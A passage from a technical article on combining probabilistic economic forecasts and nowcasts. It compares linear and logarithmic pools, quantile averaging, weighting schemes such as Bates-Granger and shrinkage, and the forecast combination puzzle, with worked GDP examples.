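If all the forecasters started from a flat prior $p(y)$, each density $f_i(y)$ is proportional to $p(x_i \mid y)$, and the product is the correct combined density. If they shared an informative prior, the product counts it $n$ times, and the user has to divide by it $n - 1$ times. For normal components, the precisions add instead of averaging. In the example they sum to 2.25, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.67 and leaves the mean at 1.67.

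Independence is a poor assumption for nowcasts. If three teams run the same model on the same data and all report a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplying their distributions reduces the standard deviation to 0.58, although nobody has learned anything new. The other rules return the common forecast unchanged. Multiplying three GDP nowcasts that each have a standard deviation of 1.45 points would reduce it to 0.84, even though all three share the error from BEA's later revision.

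A full Bayesian combination can account for such shared errors, but it needs a model of how the forecasters' errors depend on each other. Linear and logarithmic pools are more popular because this model is hard to specify, according to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (2021).

### Why the widths differ

| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of growth above 4% |
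|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.00 | 1.63 | −0.3 to 5.1 | 11% |
| Quantile averaging (mean) | 2.00 | 1.33 | −0.2 to 4.2 | 7% |
| Quantile averaging (median) | 1.93 | 1.15 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 2% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.67 | 1.15 | −0.2 to 3.6 | 2% |
| Multiplication | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 to 2.8 | 0.02% |

The largest standard deviation is 2.4 times the smallest. Part of the difference arises because only the linear pool adds the disagreement between forecasts to its variance. Without that addition, its standard deviation would be 1.41. Another part comes from how the rules average widths. The linear pool averages variances, which gives the wide third nowcast a lot of influence, while quantile averaging averages standard deviations and the logarithmic pool averages precisions. The largest part comes from multiplication, which counts three forecasts as three times as much evidence as one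 and so gives a result narrower than the logarithmic pool's by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$.

The choice of rule therefore depends on what one believes about the forecasters. The linear pool is suitable if the forecasts are alternative accounts of what is happening and any of them could be right, because their differences then reflect real uncertainty about the outcome. Quantile averaging makes more sense if the forecasters are all trying to describe the same distribution and make small random errors. Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing between the two rules on this basis when there are no outcomes to test them on. The median version of quantile averaging also allows for a minority of forecasters who are badly wrong.

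The logarithmic pool moves towards the narrowest distribution, which is a mistake if that forecaster is overconfident, so it is suitable only if the stated widths can be trusted. Multiplying the distributions requires the same trust, and the forecasters' evidence must also be independent.

### Calibrated forecasts and the linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that averaging calibrated probabilities of a single event gives an uncalibrated forecast, unless the probabilities are identical. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, extended the result to whole distributions and showed that the linear pool of calibrated, non-identical distributions is always too wide.

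The proof is short. Let $Z_i = F_i(Y)$ be the level of forecaster $i$'s distribution at which the final value $Y$ falls. If the forecaster is calibrated, $Z_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its variance is 1/12. For the linear pool, the corresponding level is $Z = \sum_i w_i Z_i$, so

$$\text{Var}(Z) = \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j\, \text{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j) \le \frac{1}{12}$$

No covariance can exceed 1/12, and all of them equal 1/12 only if the forecasts are always the same. Otherwise the variance of $Z$ is less than 1/12, so $Z$ is too often near the middle. Final values fall in the tails of the pool less often than they should, so the pool's intervals are too wide. This holds for any set of positive weights.

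Knüppel and Krüger worked out how much too wide. Write $M_i$ for forecaster $i$'s mean, $\bar{M}$ for the pooled mean and $D$ for the disagreement. Then

$$(Y - \bar{M})^2 = \sum_i w_i (Y - M_i)^2 - D$$

If the components' stated variances are right on average, the expected squared error of the pooled mean is the average variance minus the expected disagreement, $E(D)$. The linear pool's variance is the average variance plus disagreement, so it is too large by $2E(D)$ on average. If the three nowcasters' variances, which average 2, were right on average, and 0.67 were their usual disagreement, the pooled mean would typically miss by $\sqrt{2 - 0.67} = 1.15$ points, compared with the linear pool's standard deviation of 1.63.

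A special case of an example in the same paper shows where the excess comes from. Let $Y = X_1 + X_2 + U$, where the parts are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster sees only $X_1$ and correctly states a normal distribution with mean $X_1$ and variance 2. The other does the same with $X_2$. The linear pool has an average variance of 2.5, but the mean squared error of its mean is 1.5.

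Someone who knew both $X_1$ and $X_2$ would do better still, with a mean of $X_1 + X_2$ and a variance of 1. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, each forecaster predicts 1 and every rule in the table gives a mean of 1, but the mean given both values is 2. Pooling the data would be better than pooling the forecasts, but the data are often confidential, too large to share, or part of an expert's background knowledge.

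### Correcting the width

The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed, adjusts the linear pool's probabilities after averaging:

$$G(y) = B_{\alpha,\beta}\left(\sum_i w_i F_i(y)\right)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 with a shape set by $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a straight line and leaves the linear pool unchanged. Equal values above 1 narrow the distribution, and equal values below 1 widen it. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, for example, $B(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3$, which equals 0.05 at $x = 0.135$, so the linear pool's 13.5% quantile becomes the new 5% quantile. For the three nowcasts, the 90% interval would shrink from [−0.3, 5.1] to [0.4, 3.7].

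In practice the forecaster chooses $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the weights that give the best average logarithmic score on past cases. Gneiting and Ranjan tried this on forecasts of maximum temperature two days ahead at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, made from eight weather model runs. They fitted the parameters on 500 days and tested them on 559 others. The best single forecast had a logarithmic score of 2.04 (lower is better), the linear pool 2.01 and the beta-transformed pool 1.96. The linear pool beat every component even though its distribution was much too wide. A simpler correction, the spread-adjusted linear pool, also scored 1.96. It multiplies each component's spread around its own median by a common factor $c$, estimated here at 0.77.

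The same corrections can bring little improvement. For daily S&P 500 returns, with over 4,000 days in each of the training and test periods, they improved the score only in the third decimal place. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend the plain linear pool when there are few past cases, because errors in estimating the extra parameters can outweigh the benefit. The beta-transformed version is still less widely used, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

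Quarterly economic data are scarce. Knüppel and Krüger combined two forecasts of US inflation, with equal weights, for about 170 quarters from 1976 to 2018. They also tried a centred linear pool, which removes disagreement from the variance by shifting all components to their common mean before averaging them. Five quarters ahead, the centred pool had a better logarithmic score than the linear pool (1.656 against 1.669, where lower is better). One quarter ahead, there was no significant difference. The beta-transformed pool, which they refitted as data accumulated, never differed significantly from the centred one. Both component forecasts already overstated uncertainty in this test, which favours any rule that gives a narrower result.

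### When the components are too narrow

The miscalibration theorem assumes that the components are calibrated, and real forecasts often aren't. If they are too narrow, the linear pool's extra width can be an advantage. Gneiting and Ranjan themselves suggest that this partly explains the linear pool's success in practice. An earlier version of their paper, *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), advises leaving the spread unadjusted when experts are overconfident. There is also evidence that economists are overconfident. In *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, Diebold, Shin and Zhang looked for the best mixtures of eurozone inflation forecasts, which tended to move probability from the centre to the tails from the 2008 financial crisis onwards.

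By the variance formulas, the linear pool has the right width to correct its components' overconfidence if their average squared error exceeds their average stated variance by twice the disagreement. The three nowcasts' stated variances average 2, so their average squared error would have to be 3.33, making typical errors about 30% larger than the stated variances imply.

The disagreement between forecasts may not match the amount by which they understate their uncertainty. If each of the three estimates of US growth from 28 October had come with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the linear pool's standard deviation would have been 0.39, still far below the New York model's typical miss of 1.45. When forecasters are overconfident because of an error they share, the linear pool widens the combined distribution too little.

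### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles give the same mean, but the quantile average has the lower variance unless the components are identical. *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (2026) lists them as the two common approaches in that field. Tests of which is better have given conflicting results.

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the linear pool, which averages probabilities, with quantile averaging on GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. The second result is surprising because quantile averaging makes the distribution even narrower. Lichtendahl et al. explain that the shape of this distribution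 can still make it the better forecast.

Cooke found nearly the opposite in 49 studies in which experts gave distributions for quantities from their own fields. The studies covered topics such as volcanic eruptions and food safety and included 580 test questions with known answers. Only 26% of the 530 experts passed a calibration test at the 5% significance level. The linear pool of each study's experts failed the test in 2 studies, whereas the quantile average failed in 28.

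Those figures somewhat overstate the linear pool's advantage. Each study had between 7 and 21 test questions, too few to detect overly wide intervals. With ten questions, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain all the answers about a third of the time, so containing every answer is weak evidence that the intervals are too wide. Quantile averages were also about twice as informative on Cooke's measure of how concentrated a distribution is. On a combined score that multiplies calibration by informativeness, the linear pool averaged 0.15 and quantile averaging 0.14.

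The type of forecaster may explain much of the conflict. Professional economists follow the same published data, and their distributions tend to overlap. Experts on an obscure quantity can state narrow ranges that barely overlap, and quantile averaging then discards the most uncertainty.

Howerton and colleagues tested the effect of such differences in a simulation. Four models predicted an epidemic in a population of 1,000 people over a year, each with a different transmission rate. In one version, two of the models also assumed that immunity wears off, and two that it lasts. The researchers simulated outcomes under ten sets of true conditions. The linear pool scored better than quantile averaging in 84% of outcomes for the total number of cases, which depends heavily on whether people can catch the disease again. Quantile averaging scored better in 54% of outcomes for the size of the peak,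 which comes before immunity has time to fade. That share was 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences were like random errors around the truth. All the simulated outcomes came from the same family of models as the predictions, but real epidemics may not fit that family.

### Two peaks and outliers

Quantile averaging performed badly on total cases because the disease either died out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or stayed in the population and caused 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool had a peak in each range, but the quantile average put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where few outcomes occurred. In another version, every model allowed for both lasting and fading immunity, and the two rules gave similar results.

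A simpler case shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose one forecaster states a normal distribution with mean 0 and another states one with mean 6, both with a standard deviation of 1. The linear pool has peaks at 0 and 6 and gives a 2% probability of a value between 2 and 4, as does each forecaster. Quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool both give a single peak at 3 and a 68% probability for the same range. Multiplication gives 84%. If the forecasters disagree about which of two things has happened, only the linear pool is reasonable. Even then, its mean of 3 is a value neither forecaster expects, so it is better to publish the two peaks and their probabilities.

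An outlier causes similar problems. Suppose the third nowcaster's mean had been 10% instead of 3%, with everything else unchanged. The linear pool would have a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 4.3, with a third of its probability around 10. Quantile averaging would give a 90% interval from 2.1 to 6.5, which excludes the means of all three nowcasts. The logarithmic pool's mean would rise only to 2.4, because the outlier is the widest of the three forecasts. A narrow outlier would have more influence. The median of the quantiles would be almost exactly the second nowcast, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.

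Trimming is a compromise between the mean and the median. At each value of $y$, the forecaster discards the components' highest and lowest probabilities and averages the rest. The Scenario Modeling Hub used this method to narrow its linear pool. In Howerton and colleagues' simulation, adding a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate made the linear pool much wider, and trimming improved the pool's forecast of the peak in 69% of outcomes. Discarding the innermost probabilities instead makes the result wider, which can help if the forecasts are overconfident and close together.

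Whether to trim a forecast depends on why it is an outlier. A forecast from a team that misread a data file should have no influence. But in England's 2022 mpox outbreak, a nowcaster who knew about the slower laboratory tests might well have been the outlier among several who didn't. Taking the median would then have removed the one forecast that allowed for the delay.

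## Choosing weights when errors are shared

The examples so far gave every forecaster the same weight. The best weights depend both on each forecaster's record and on how far the forecasters make the same mistakes.

### The error-minimising weights

Suppose two forecasts have errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ that average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first forecast has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the variance of the combined error is

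$$V(w) = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger introduced this approach in 1969. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces one of Bates and Granger's examples, monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. One method had a mean squared error of 196 and another 188, but the plain average of their forecasts had an error of only 150, because the two methods sometimes missed in opposite directions. Applied to the same twelve pairs of errors, the formula gives the first method a weight of 0.47 and lowers the mean squared error to 149.9, so nearly all of the benefit came from averaging rather than from choosing the weights.

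The formula can also give extreme weights. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.8,

$$w^* = \frac{2.25 - 1.2}{1 + 2.25 - 2.4} = \frac{1.05}{0.85} \approx 1.24$$

so the second forecast gets a weight of −0.24. If the first forecast is 3% and the second 4%, the combined forecast is about 2.8%, lower than both. This makes sense if the correlation is right. An error that both forecasters make tends to be larger in the second forecast, so when the second is above the first, both are probably too high. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, note that one weight turns negative whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.67 here.

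Such weights are unreliable because the correlation is known only approximately. With 20 past cases, a 95% confidence interval around an estimated correlation of 0.8 runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. Over that range, the first forecast's best weight rises from 0.89 to 1.78. The possible gain is also small. The weights of 1.24 and −0.24 give a standard deviation of 0.98, compared with 1 for the first forecast alone. If the true correlation is 0.6, the same weights give 1.06, which is worse than ignoring the second forecast.

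Negative weights cause a further problem when the forecasts are probability distributions, because a linear pool with a negative weight can assign negative probabilities. Forecasters therefore usually keep weights between 0 and 1, which in this example would give the first forecast all the weight.

For $N$ forecasts, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of their errors and $\iota$ a column of ones. The best weights and the resulting variance are

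$$w^* = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}, \qquad V^* = \frac{1}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}$$

For eight forecasts, $\Sigma$ contains 8 variances and 28 covariances. Ten years of quarterly data provide only 40 errors per forecaster from which to estimate them. If the errors are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to weights proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$. A compromise by Soule and colleagues, which Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use as a starting point, assumes the same correlation $\rho$ for every pair:

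$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\left(\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{\sigma_i} - \rho\sum_j \frac{1}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

This needs nine estimates for eight forecasters instead of 36, although it can still produce negative weights.

### Errors that no weights can remove

Suppose all forecasters make the same additional error, unrelated to their individual errors. Every entry of $\Sigma$ then rises by the variance of that error, but the best weights stay the same (Elliott and Liao, 2025, *Combining Forecasts*). Because the weights add up to 1, the combined forecast contains the whole shared error whatever the weights are.

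The revision to a GDP figure is an error that all the forecasts share. If it is equally related to all the forecasters' errors against the first release, weights learned from first releases are also right for the final value, so they can be chosen before that value is known. If revisions are news, first releases even make the weights easier to learn, because the errors contain less shared variation. But a model that predicts part of the measurement error in the first release would get too much weight. GDPNow might be such a model, because it imitates the official calculation.

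Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding forecasts. Suppose $N$ forecasts each have an error standard deviation of $s$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of their equal average is the sum of $N$ variances of $s^2$ and $N(N-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, divided by $N^2$:

$$\text{Var} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right]$$

Only the second part shrinks as $N$ grows. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, get the same result by splitting each error into a shock common to all forecasters and a part specific to each forecaster. In their model, $r$ is the common shock's share of the error variance.

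With eight forecasts and $r = 0.7$, the standard deviation of the average is $0.86s$. If the errors were independent, it would be $0.35s$. The number of independent forecasts that would be as accurate is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

which is 8/5.9, or about 1.4.

| Correlation $r$ | Standard deviation of an average of eight | Independent forecasts it is worth | Limit for any number of forecasts |
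|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 s | 8 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.62 s | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 s | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 s | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 s | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The correlation is probably even higher for the three growth estimates of 28 October. If their disagreement of 0.3 points is typical, and each estimate typically misses the later figure by 1.45 points, then $r$ is about $1 - 0.3^2/1.45^2 = 0.96$, and the three together are as informative as 1.03 independent estimates.

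A forecast made from different data can improve the average even if it is less accurate than the others. Adding a ninth forecast of the same kind to the eight with $r = 0.7$ would lower the standard deviation of the average by less than 1%. Suppose instead that the ninth forecaster's errors are 50% larger but unrelated to everyone else's. Giving that forecast an equal weight of one ninth lowers the standard deviation from $0.86s$ to $0.78s$, and giving it the best weight, about a quarter, lowers it to $0.75s$. The same arithmetic applies to AI capability estimates, many of which rely on measurements from one source.

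### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weights often do as well as estimated ones, or better. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. In their comparison of output growth forecasts for seven countries, the best weighting schemes often made little or no use of past performance, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017).

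Elliott and Liao tested this on US GDP forecasts from 1968 to 2019. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, they found 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all forecast the same 40 or more quarters. The estimated weights necessarily fitted the data used to estimate them at least as well as equal weights did. On new data, equal weights were more accurate in about half the groups.

Estimation error is the usual explanation. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to the errors that arise when forecasters estimate weights from a limited number of cases. Claeskens and colleagues show how these errors affect the result. If the estimated weight $\hat{w}$ varies independently of the two forecasts, the combined variance is

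$$V(E\hat{w}) + \text{Var}(\hat{w})\,\text{Var}(e_1 - e_2)$$

The first term is the variance with a fixed weight, and the second is the increase in variance from estimating the weight. For $N$ forecasts and $T$ past cases, Elliott and Liao put this increase at about $V^*(N-1)/T$ under favourable conditions. With eight forecasts and 40 quarters, the increase is about 17.5%.

Estimated weights are better only if this cost is less than the loss from using equal ones. For two forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, the formulas give a break-even point:

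- If one forecaster's standard deviation is 5% larger than the other's, estimation pays after about 150 cases.
- If it is 10% larger, about 40 cases are enough.
- If it is 50% larger, a handful will do.

In the survey, most forecasters had similar error variances, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices with these features, leaving out cases in which the best weights were negative. In the vast majority of the remaining cases, using the exact best weights instead of equal ones would have reduced the error by less than 5%. Estimating the weights for seven forecasts from 100 past cases increases the error by 6%, which is more than that gain.

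Equal weights are optimal if every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum, which means each forecaster's error has the same covariance with the error of the group average. An accurate forecaster whose errors resemble everyone else's may therefore deserve no extra weight.

Changes in performance are another explanation. If the best weights change over time, a regression on past data estimates something like their average, which may not suit the next forecast. Some GDP nowcasters use time-varying weights for this reason. But using only the recent half of the record doubles the variance of the estimated weights.

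*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) attributes the puzzle less to the weights than to errors in estimating the component models. It argues that these errors cause so much variation that a test can distinguish two combinations only if their weights are very different. This is compatible with some loss of accuracy from estimating the weights, since accuracy changes little near the best weights. For two forecasts whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, moving from equal weights to 0.7 and 0.3 raises the error variance only from 0.90 to 0.92. A short test cannot reliably detect such a difference, so in some comparisons where equal weights reportedly did better, the methods were probably about equally accurate.

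### Learning weights from a short record

Estimating fewer quantities can reduce the estimation error in the weights. The simplest option is to ignore the correlations, as Smith and Wallis recommend, and make each weight inversely proportional to the forecaster's past mean squared error. The weights are then always positive and fairly stable, but this method counts copies of the same model separately. If two of three equally accurate forecasters run the same model and the third is independent, each gets a third of the weight, so the shared model gets two thirds when it should get half.

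Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equality:

$$w_i = \frac{\lambda}{N} + (1-\lambda)\,\hat{w}_i$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights of 1.24 and −0.24 become 0.87 and 0.13. The combined standard deviation is then 1.03, close to the minimum of 0.98 and well below the 1.19 from equal weights. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights on one period and chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest squared error on a later one. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) describes a related method, proposed by Diebold and Shin in 2019, that adds a penalty for departing from equal weights. Some versions first drop some forecasts, then shrink the weights on the rest towards equality.

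Some methods also rely only on dropping forecasters. One approach scores each forecaster by how much their past forecasts improved the group average and removes those who made it worse. A forecaster with a poor individual record can stay if their errors offset those of others. Elliott and Liao instead try every subset of three or more forecasts and keep the one whose equally weighted average had the smallest past error.

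For full distributions, a proper scoring rule takes the place of the squared error. *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) gives a formula that adds up each model's past scores. With the logarithmic score as a penalty, it is

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\sum_t \text{LogS}(f_{i,t}, y_t)\right)$$

These weights soon concentrate on a single model. If one of two models scores better by 0.1 per case on average, it has 98% of the weight after 40 cases. That is reasonable if one of the models is true, but combining is most useful when none of them is.

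Stacking instead chooses the weights that would have given the combined forecast the best average score:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \text{LogS}\left(\sum_i w_i f_{i,t},\; y_t\right), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Gneiting and Ranjan chose weights for their Seattle temperature forecasts by this criterion. Because stacking scores the combined forecast, a second copy of a model does not improve it and so does not increase that model's total weight. A model that is poor on its own can still receive weight if it covers outcomes that the others miss. If forecasters submit only quantiles, the weighted interval score can replace the logarithmic one. Stacking still has to estimate $N-1$ weights, so a short record remains a problem.

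A record may also be incomplete because forecasters join and leave. When someone has no recent history, Su and colleagues assign them the average precision of the others. Their method then shrinks the weights towards those based on past performance. It also gives less weight to forecasts currently far from the group's mean, which carries the same risk as trimming. They report that the method beat simple averages and several weighting methods on Walmart sales and US economic surveys.

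### When unequal weights have paid

Unequal weights help most when some forecasters are much better than others. Claeskens and colleagues simulated pairs of forecasts and estimated the weights from about 30 observations. Ignoring the correlation between the forecasts' errors kept most of the benefit of unequal weights with much less risk. When one forecast had more than twice the error variance of the other, the Bates-Granger weights, which account for the correlation, reduced the combined variance by 16% compared with equal weights. Weights that ignored the correlation reduced it by 14%. When the forecasts were about equally accurate, the Bates-Granger weights increased the variance by 3 to 4%, and weights that ignored the correlation increased it by about 1% at most.

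Groups with many near-copies are another case. Elliott and Liao simulated equally accurate forecasters, with 100 past cases for learning weights. The table gives mean squared errors on new data, each including 1.0 from a shock that nobody could predict.

| Situation | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Shrinkage | Inverse squared error | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight forecasts, six of them near-copies | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1.53 |
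| Eight forecasts, one of them redundant | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Seven forecasts, random correlations, best weights not negative | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Seven forecasts, random correlations, negative weights allowed | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

With six near-copies, averaging the subset of forecasts with the best past record reduced the error by 12% compared with equal weights. Weighting by inverse squared error gave no improvement because all the forecasters were equally accurate. The simulation favours the subset method here, since the best combination is an equal average of the two other forecasts. Someone who knows which forecasters share a model or dataset could average their forecasts first and treat the result as one forecast, without estimating anything.

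Recent tests on real data show modest gains. Feng and colleagues combined 13 predictors of US share returns for 1996 to 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, the best $\lambda$ was close to 1, which makes the weights nearly equal. These weights reduced the squared error by up to 5.4% relative to the historical average, while equal weights and fully optimised weights each did worse than that average. No method was consistently best at three and six months. At 12 and 24 months, optimised weights with a bias correction and more emphasis on recent data did best. When the data were extended to 2024, the one-month advantage remained but the overall gains were smaller.

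*The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two families of forecasting models. The network was more accurate than an equal average of two networks, one for each family, in only about 49 to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Liu and Vasnev leave the weights equal and correct the average itself. If a shared error tends to persist, the forecaster can add part of the last error to the next forecast:

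$$\tilde{f}_{t+1} = \bar{f}_{t+1} + \gamma\,(y_t - \bar{f}_t)$$

where $\bar{f}_t$ is the equal average for period $t$. In the airline example, $\gamma = 0.5$ reduces the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than averaging had brought. In the US survey from 1969 to 2025, without the pandemic years, the same correction reduced the typical error by about 15% for GDP, unemployment and industrial production, but not for consumer prices. With the pandemic included, it made unemployment forecasts 16% worse.

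Those gains assume that the forecaster knows the last outcome, but survey participants forecasting the next quarter do not yet have a figure for the current one. When Liu and Vasnev used only errors that were known at the time, the best correction improved forecasts of unemployment by 1% and those of the other three series hardly at all. Replacing the missing outcome with the survey's nowcast raised the improvement for unemployment to 5%, but the other series still gained almost nothing.

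## Updating the combined forecast as data arrive

A nowcast changes when a statistical agency publishes relevant data. A combined nowcast also changes when the forecaster alters the weights, or when some component forecasts are newer than others.

### How a release changes a nowcast

A release moves a nowcast only to the extent that it differs from what the model expected. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, show this for models that forecast every series they use. If no older figures change, the change in the nowcast is a weighted sum of surprises:

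$$m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}} = \sum_j \delta_j\,(x_j - \hat{x}_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the published figure, $\hat{x}_j$ the model's forecast of it just before publication, and $\delta_j$ the weight. Economists call this the news decomposition. "News" here means the surprise in any release, whereas earlier it meant a type of revision.

For a single release the weight is

$$\delta = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}$$

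where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the nowcast's error, $\sigma_x$ that of the model's error in forecasting the release, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two errors. Suppose a model puts GDP growth at 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It expects industrial production to rise by 0.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation is 0.5. The weight is 0.5 × 1.5/0.4 = 1.875. If industrial production rises by 0.5%, the surprise is 0.3 points and the nowcast goes up by 0.56 points.

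The release also reduces the standard deviation of the nowcast to $\sigma_y\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ = 1.30. If industrial production had risen by 0.2%, the nowcast would have stayed at 2.0%, but its standard deviation would still have fallen by the same amount. In a linear model of this kind, the standard deviation depends on which figures have arrived, not on their values.

When several figures come out together, the weights must account for the correlation between their surprises. Suppose two surprises each have a correlation of 0.5 with the error in the GDP nowcast and 0.6 with each other. If both figures are one standard deviation above expectations, the single-release weights would raise the nowcast by 1.5 points, while the correct joint weights would raise it by 0.94.

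The New York Fed publishes this breakdown. investingLive's *The NY Fed Nowcast little changed on the week* (2019) reported that the bank's first-quarter nowcast slipped from 1.40% to 1.37% in one week of March 2019. Retail sales and new home sales together lowered it by 0.09 percentage points, while construction, durable goods orders and export prices raised it by 0.10. Smaller items accounted for the remaining −0.04. A nowcast can therefore barely change even when the data contain larger surprises, because they cancel out.

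Agencies often revise older figures on the day they publish new ones, and the formula does not account for these revisions. A forecaster can separate the effect of the revisions from that of the new data by running the model first with the revised older figures but without the new ones, and then adding the new ones.

For a combined forecast with mean $\bar{m} = \sum_i w_i m_i$, the change has two parts:

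$$\bar{m}' - \bar{m} = \sum_i w_i'\,(m_i' - m_i) + \sum_i (w_i' - w_i)\,m_i$$

where a prime marks the new value. The first part comes from changes in the component forecasts, the second from changes in the weights. If two models stand at 2% and 3% and the weights go from 50:50 to 20:80, the combined forecast rises by 0.3 points although neither model has moved.

### Weights that follow the release calendar

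Changing the weights during the quarter makes sense because the models use different data, which arrive at different times. The forecaster can record each model's accuracy separately for each point in the quarter. The weights on the tenth day of the second month, for example, then depend on how accurate each model's forecasts were on that day in past quarters.

Aastveit, Gerdrup and colleagues (2011), in *Nowcasting GDP in Real-Time*, updated a combined nowcast of US GDP growth as data arrived, covering 1990 to 2010. They used 516 models: 360 that each add one monthly indicator to past GDP, 144 small models of quarterly data, and 12 factor models. They sorted the monthly and quarterly data into 15 groups by release date and recalculated the nowcasts after each group's release. They first combined the nowcasts within each class of model and then combined the three results, both times using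 a linear pool weighted by past logarithmic scores. Without the first step, the indicator models would have started with 70% of the weight simply because there were so many of them.

The combined forecast's average logarithmic score (lower is better) was 0.89 at the start of the quarter, 0.77 after one month, 0.69 after two and 0.54 at the end. By the end of the sample, the indicator models had most of the weight in forecasts made early in the quarter, and the factor models had nearly all of it in forecasts made late in the quarter. The quarterly models got very little weight. Their nowcasts changed only three times a quarter, and they matched the factor models only right after a GDP release. At every stage, the combination scored about as well as the best class of models at that stage, and much better than picking a single model by past performance.

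But equal weights led to the same conclusions, so the study is stronger evidence for combining models and updating them often than for any particular weighting method.

Weights alone can't help when every model is wrong in the same direction. Aastveit, Ravazzolo and van Dijk (2014), in *Combined Density Nowcasting in an Uncertain Economic Environment*, therefore add an error term to the combination itself:

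$$y = \sum_k w_k\,\tilde{y}_k + \zeta, \qquad \zeta \sim N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $\tilde{y}_k$ is a random draw from model $k$'s distribution, and $\zeta$ covers whatever all the models miss. The unobserved $z_k$ drift from quarter to quarter and respond to each model's recent performance, and the exponentials keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1. An algorithm simulates many possible paths for the weights and counts those that fit the outcomes more heavily, so the result includes uncertainty about the weights. The $\zeta$ term keeps the combined distribution wide even if all the models agree, and the linear pool has no comparable term.

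The study applied this method to four factor models of US growth for the same period and compared it with Bayesian model averaging, which uses the exponential weights on past logarithmic scores described earlier.

| Time of nowcast | Logarithmic score, model averaging | Logarithmic score, new method | Mean squared error, model averaging | Mean squared error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the quarter | 1.44 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
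| Day 10 of the second month | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Late in the third month | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Day 10 after the quarter | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

From the second month on, the two methods have nearly the same squared error, so the better scores must come from the width and shape of the distribution. The estimated $\sigma$ was usually larger early in the quarter and seemed to rise in recessions.

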